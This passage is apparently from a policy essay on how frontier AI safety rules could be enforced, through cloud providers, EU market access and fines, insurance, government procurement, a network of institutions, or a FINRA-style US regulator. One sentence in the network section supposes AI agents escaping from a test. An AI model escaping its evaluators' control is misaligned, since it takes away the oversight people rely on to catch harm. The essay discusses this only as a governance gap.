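Cloud companies are the closest equivalent to correspondent banks. They rent computing power to developers who do not own enough, and they could ask a customer for evidence of safety testing just as a bank asks where money came from. They would notice a large training run long before it finished. A run of 10^26 calculations on chips that each do 10^15 useful calculations a second takes 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 1.16 million chip-days, which would occupy ten thousand chips for nearly four months.

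A cloud company would notice much less when a customer used a finished model than when a customer trained a new one, since running agents takes far fewer chips and looks like ordinary business. The cloud companies also have a conflict of interest that most correspondent banks lack. Google develops frontier models, Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. They would be happier to question a small foreign start-up than a company they profit from. The strongest developers increasingly have their own data centres, so enforcement through cloud companies would work best on the least important developers.

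Access to the European market is the only means of enforcement on the list that a public authority already controls under a law about AI. Its strength depends on whether the Commission fines a developer or shuts it out of the market. For example, a developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, or 3% of worldwide turnover. If three more months of safety testing before a release would cost the developer $2 billion, or 5% of its turnover, paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying. Losing the European market would cost it $8 billion a year, so obeying would then be cheaper.

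The Commission can restrict a model's sale, but developers know that this would also hurt European hospitals and firms, which would lose the model. Developers can also release a model in Europe months later than elsewhere, or keep it for their own use, where the Commission has the least power. Still, other countries often copy European rules, and companies often find it easier to follow one set of procedures everywhere.

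Insurers could charge careless developers more, as they do reckless drivers, but there is little sign of this so far. They set prices from records of past losses, and large AI accidents are too rare for that. Some American insurers have instead started to exclude AI claims from ordinary liability policies. No general rule requires frontier developers to buy insurance, and the biggest could pay for most accidents themselves. Governments could make cover compulsory, as many do for nuclear power stations. Because a company needs liability insurance only if it can be sued, the Paris signatories took a first step towards this when they recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

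Public procurement is the easiest place to start. The nine Paris governments could agree now to buy AI only from developers that publish a Hiroshima report, and later only from those whose report an outsider has checked. This would need no treaty and, in most cases, probably no new law. A developer that does not want government contracts can sell to private customers instead, and a defence ministry that wants the strongest model will ask for an exemption. But governments are large and prestigious customers, and private buyers often copy their requirements, so Meta and xAI would lose something by not reporting.

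Procurement and the European market look like the most promising sources of enforcement, because governments that favour stricter rules control both. They would probably sway a developer that wanted to sell widely and was undecided about testing, but would have little effect on a developer that cared mainly about being first, or on a government that wanted that developer to be first.

Thousands of banks may react to a grey listing, and no minister can order them to stop. A single government or a handful of companies controls each of the AI levers except insurance, which makes those levers quicker to use but also quicker to drop in a trade negotiation.

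### A looser network, or an American regulator

Konstantinos Komaitis, a specialist in internet governance, rejects a single central body in favor of a distributed network of existing institutions, each keeping the part of the work it does best. The G7 ministers leaned the same way in October, when they chose to rely on work already under way.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that no single institution has to warn the others when agents escape from a test, and each can assume that another will act. Supporters of a network can reply that a central body would have no enforcement powers of its own either. Washington controls chips, Brussels controls sales in Europe, and neither will hand that power to a new secretariat. The Financial Stability Board also relied on national regulators' powers for its success with the largest banks. This reply is strong, but the Board had one forum where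 those regulators met and one list that they all used. A network without either could easily produce only more meetings.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body led by the United States and modelled on Wall Street's self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects those firms and can fine or expel them. Federal law gives it force by requiring nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

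This design would solve problems that a new club could not. Developers would fund the inspectors' salaries, which could be high enough to keep them. Inspectors bound by confidentiality could examine unreleased models, and the body could rewrite its tests every few months without the approval of forty governments. Most importantly, it would be based in the country where most frontier developers are. But Congress would have to make membership compulsory, because otherwise a developer could leave after a bad inspection.

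Critics will say that the companies would be judging their own work, and Google, whose AI laboratory Hassabis runs, did not sign even the mild Paris text. FINRA's defenders would reply that a government agency oversees it, and an AI version would be of little use without similar oversight. The objection from abroad is harder to answer, because Canadian or Kenyan users would depend on American rules they had no part in writing, and China would not accept those rules at all. Hassabis's side can answer that American models are sold all over the world, so inspections in the United States would protect foreign users too. Those inspections would protect them from accidents, but not from decisions by the US government, such as its order in June.
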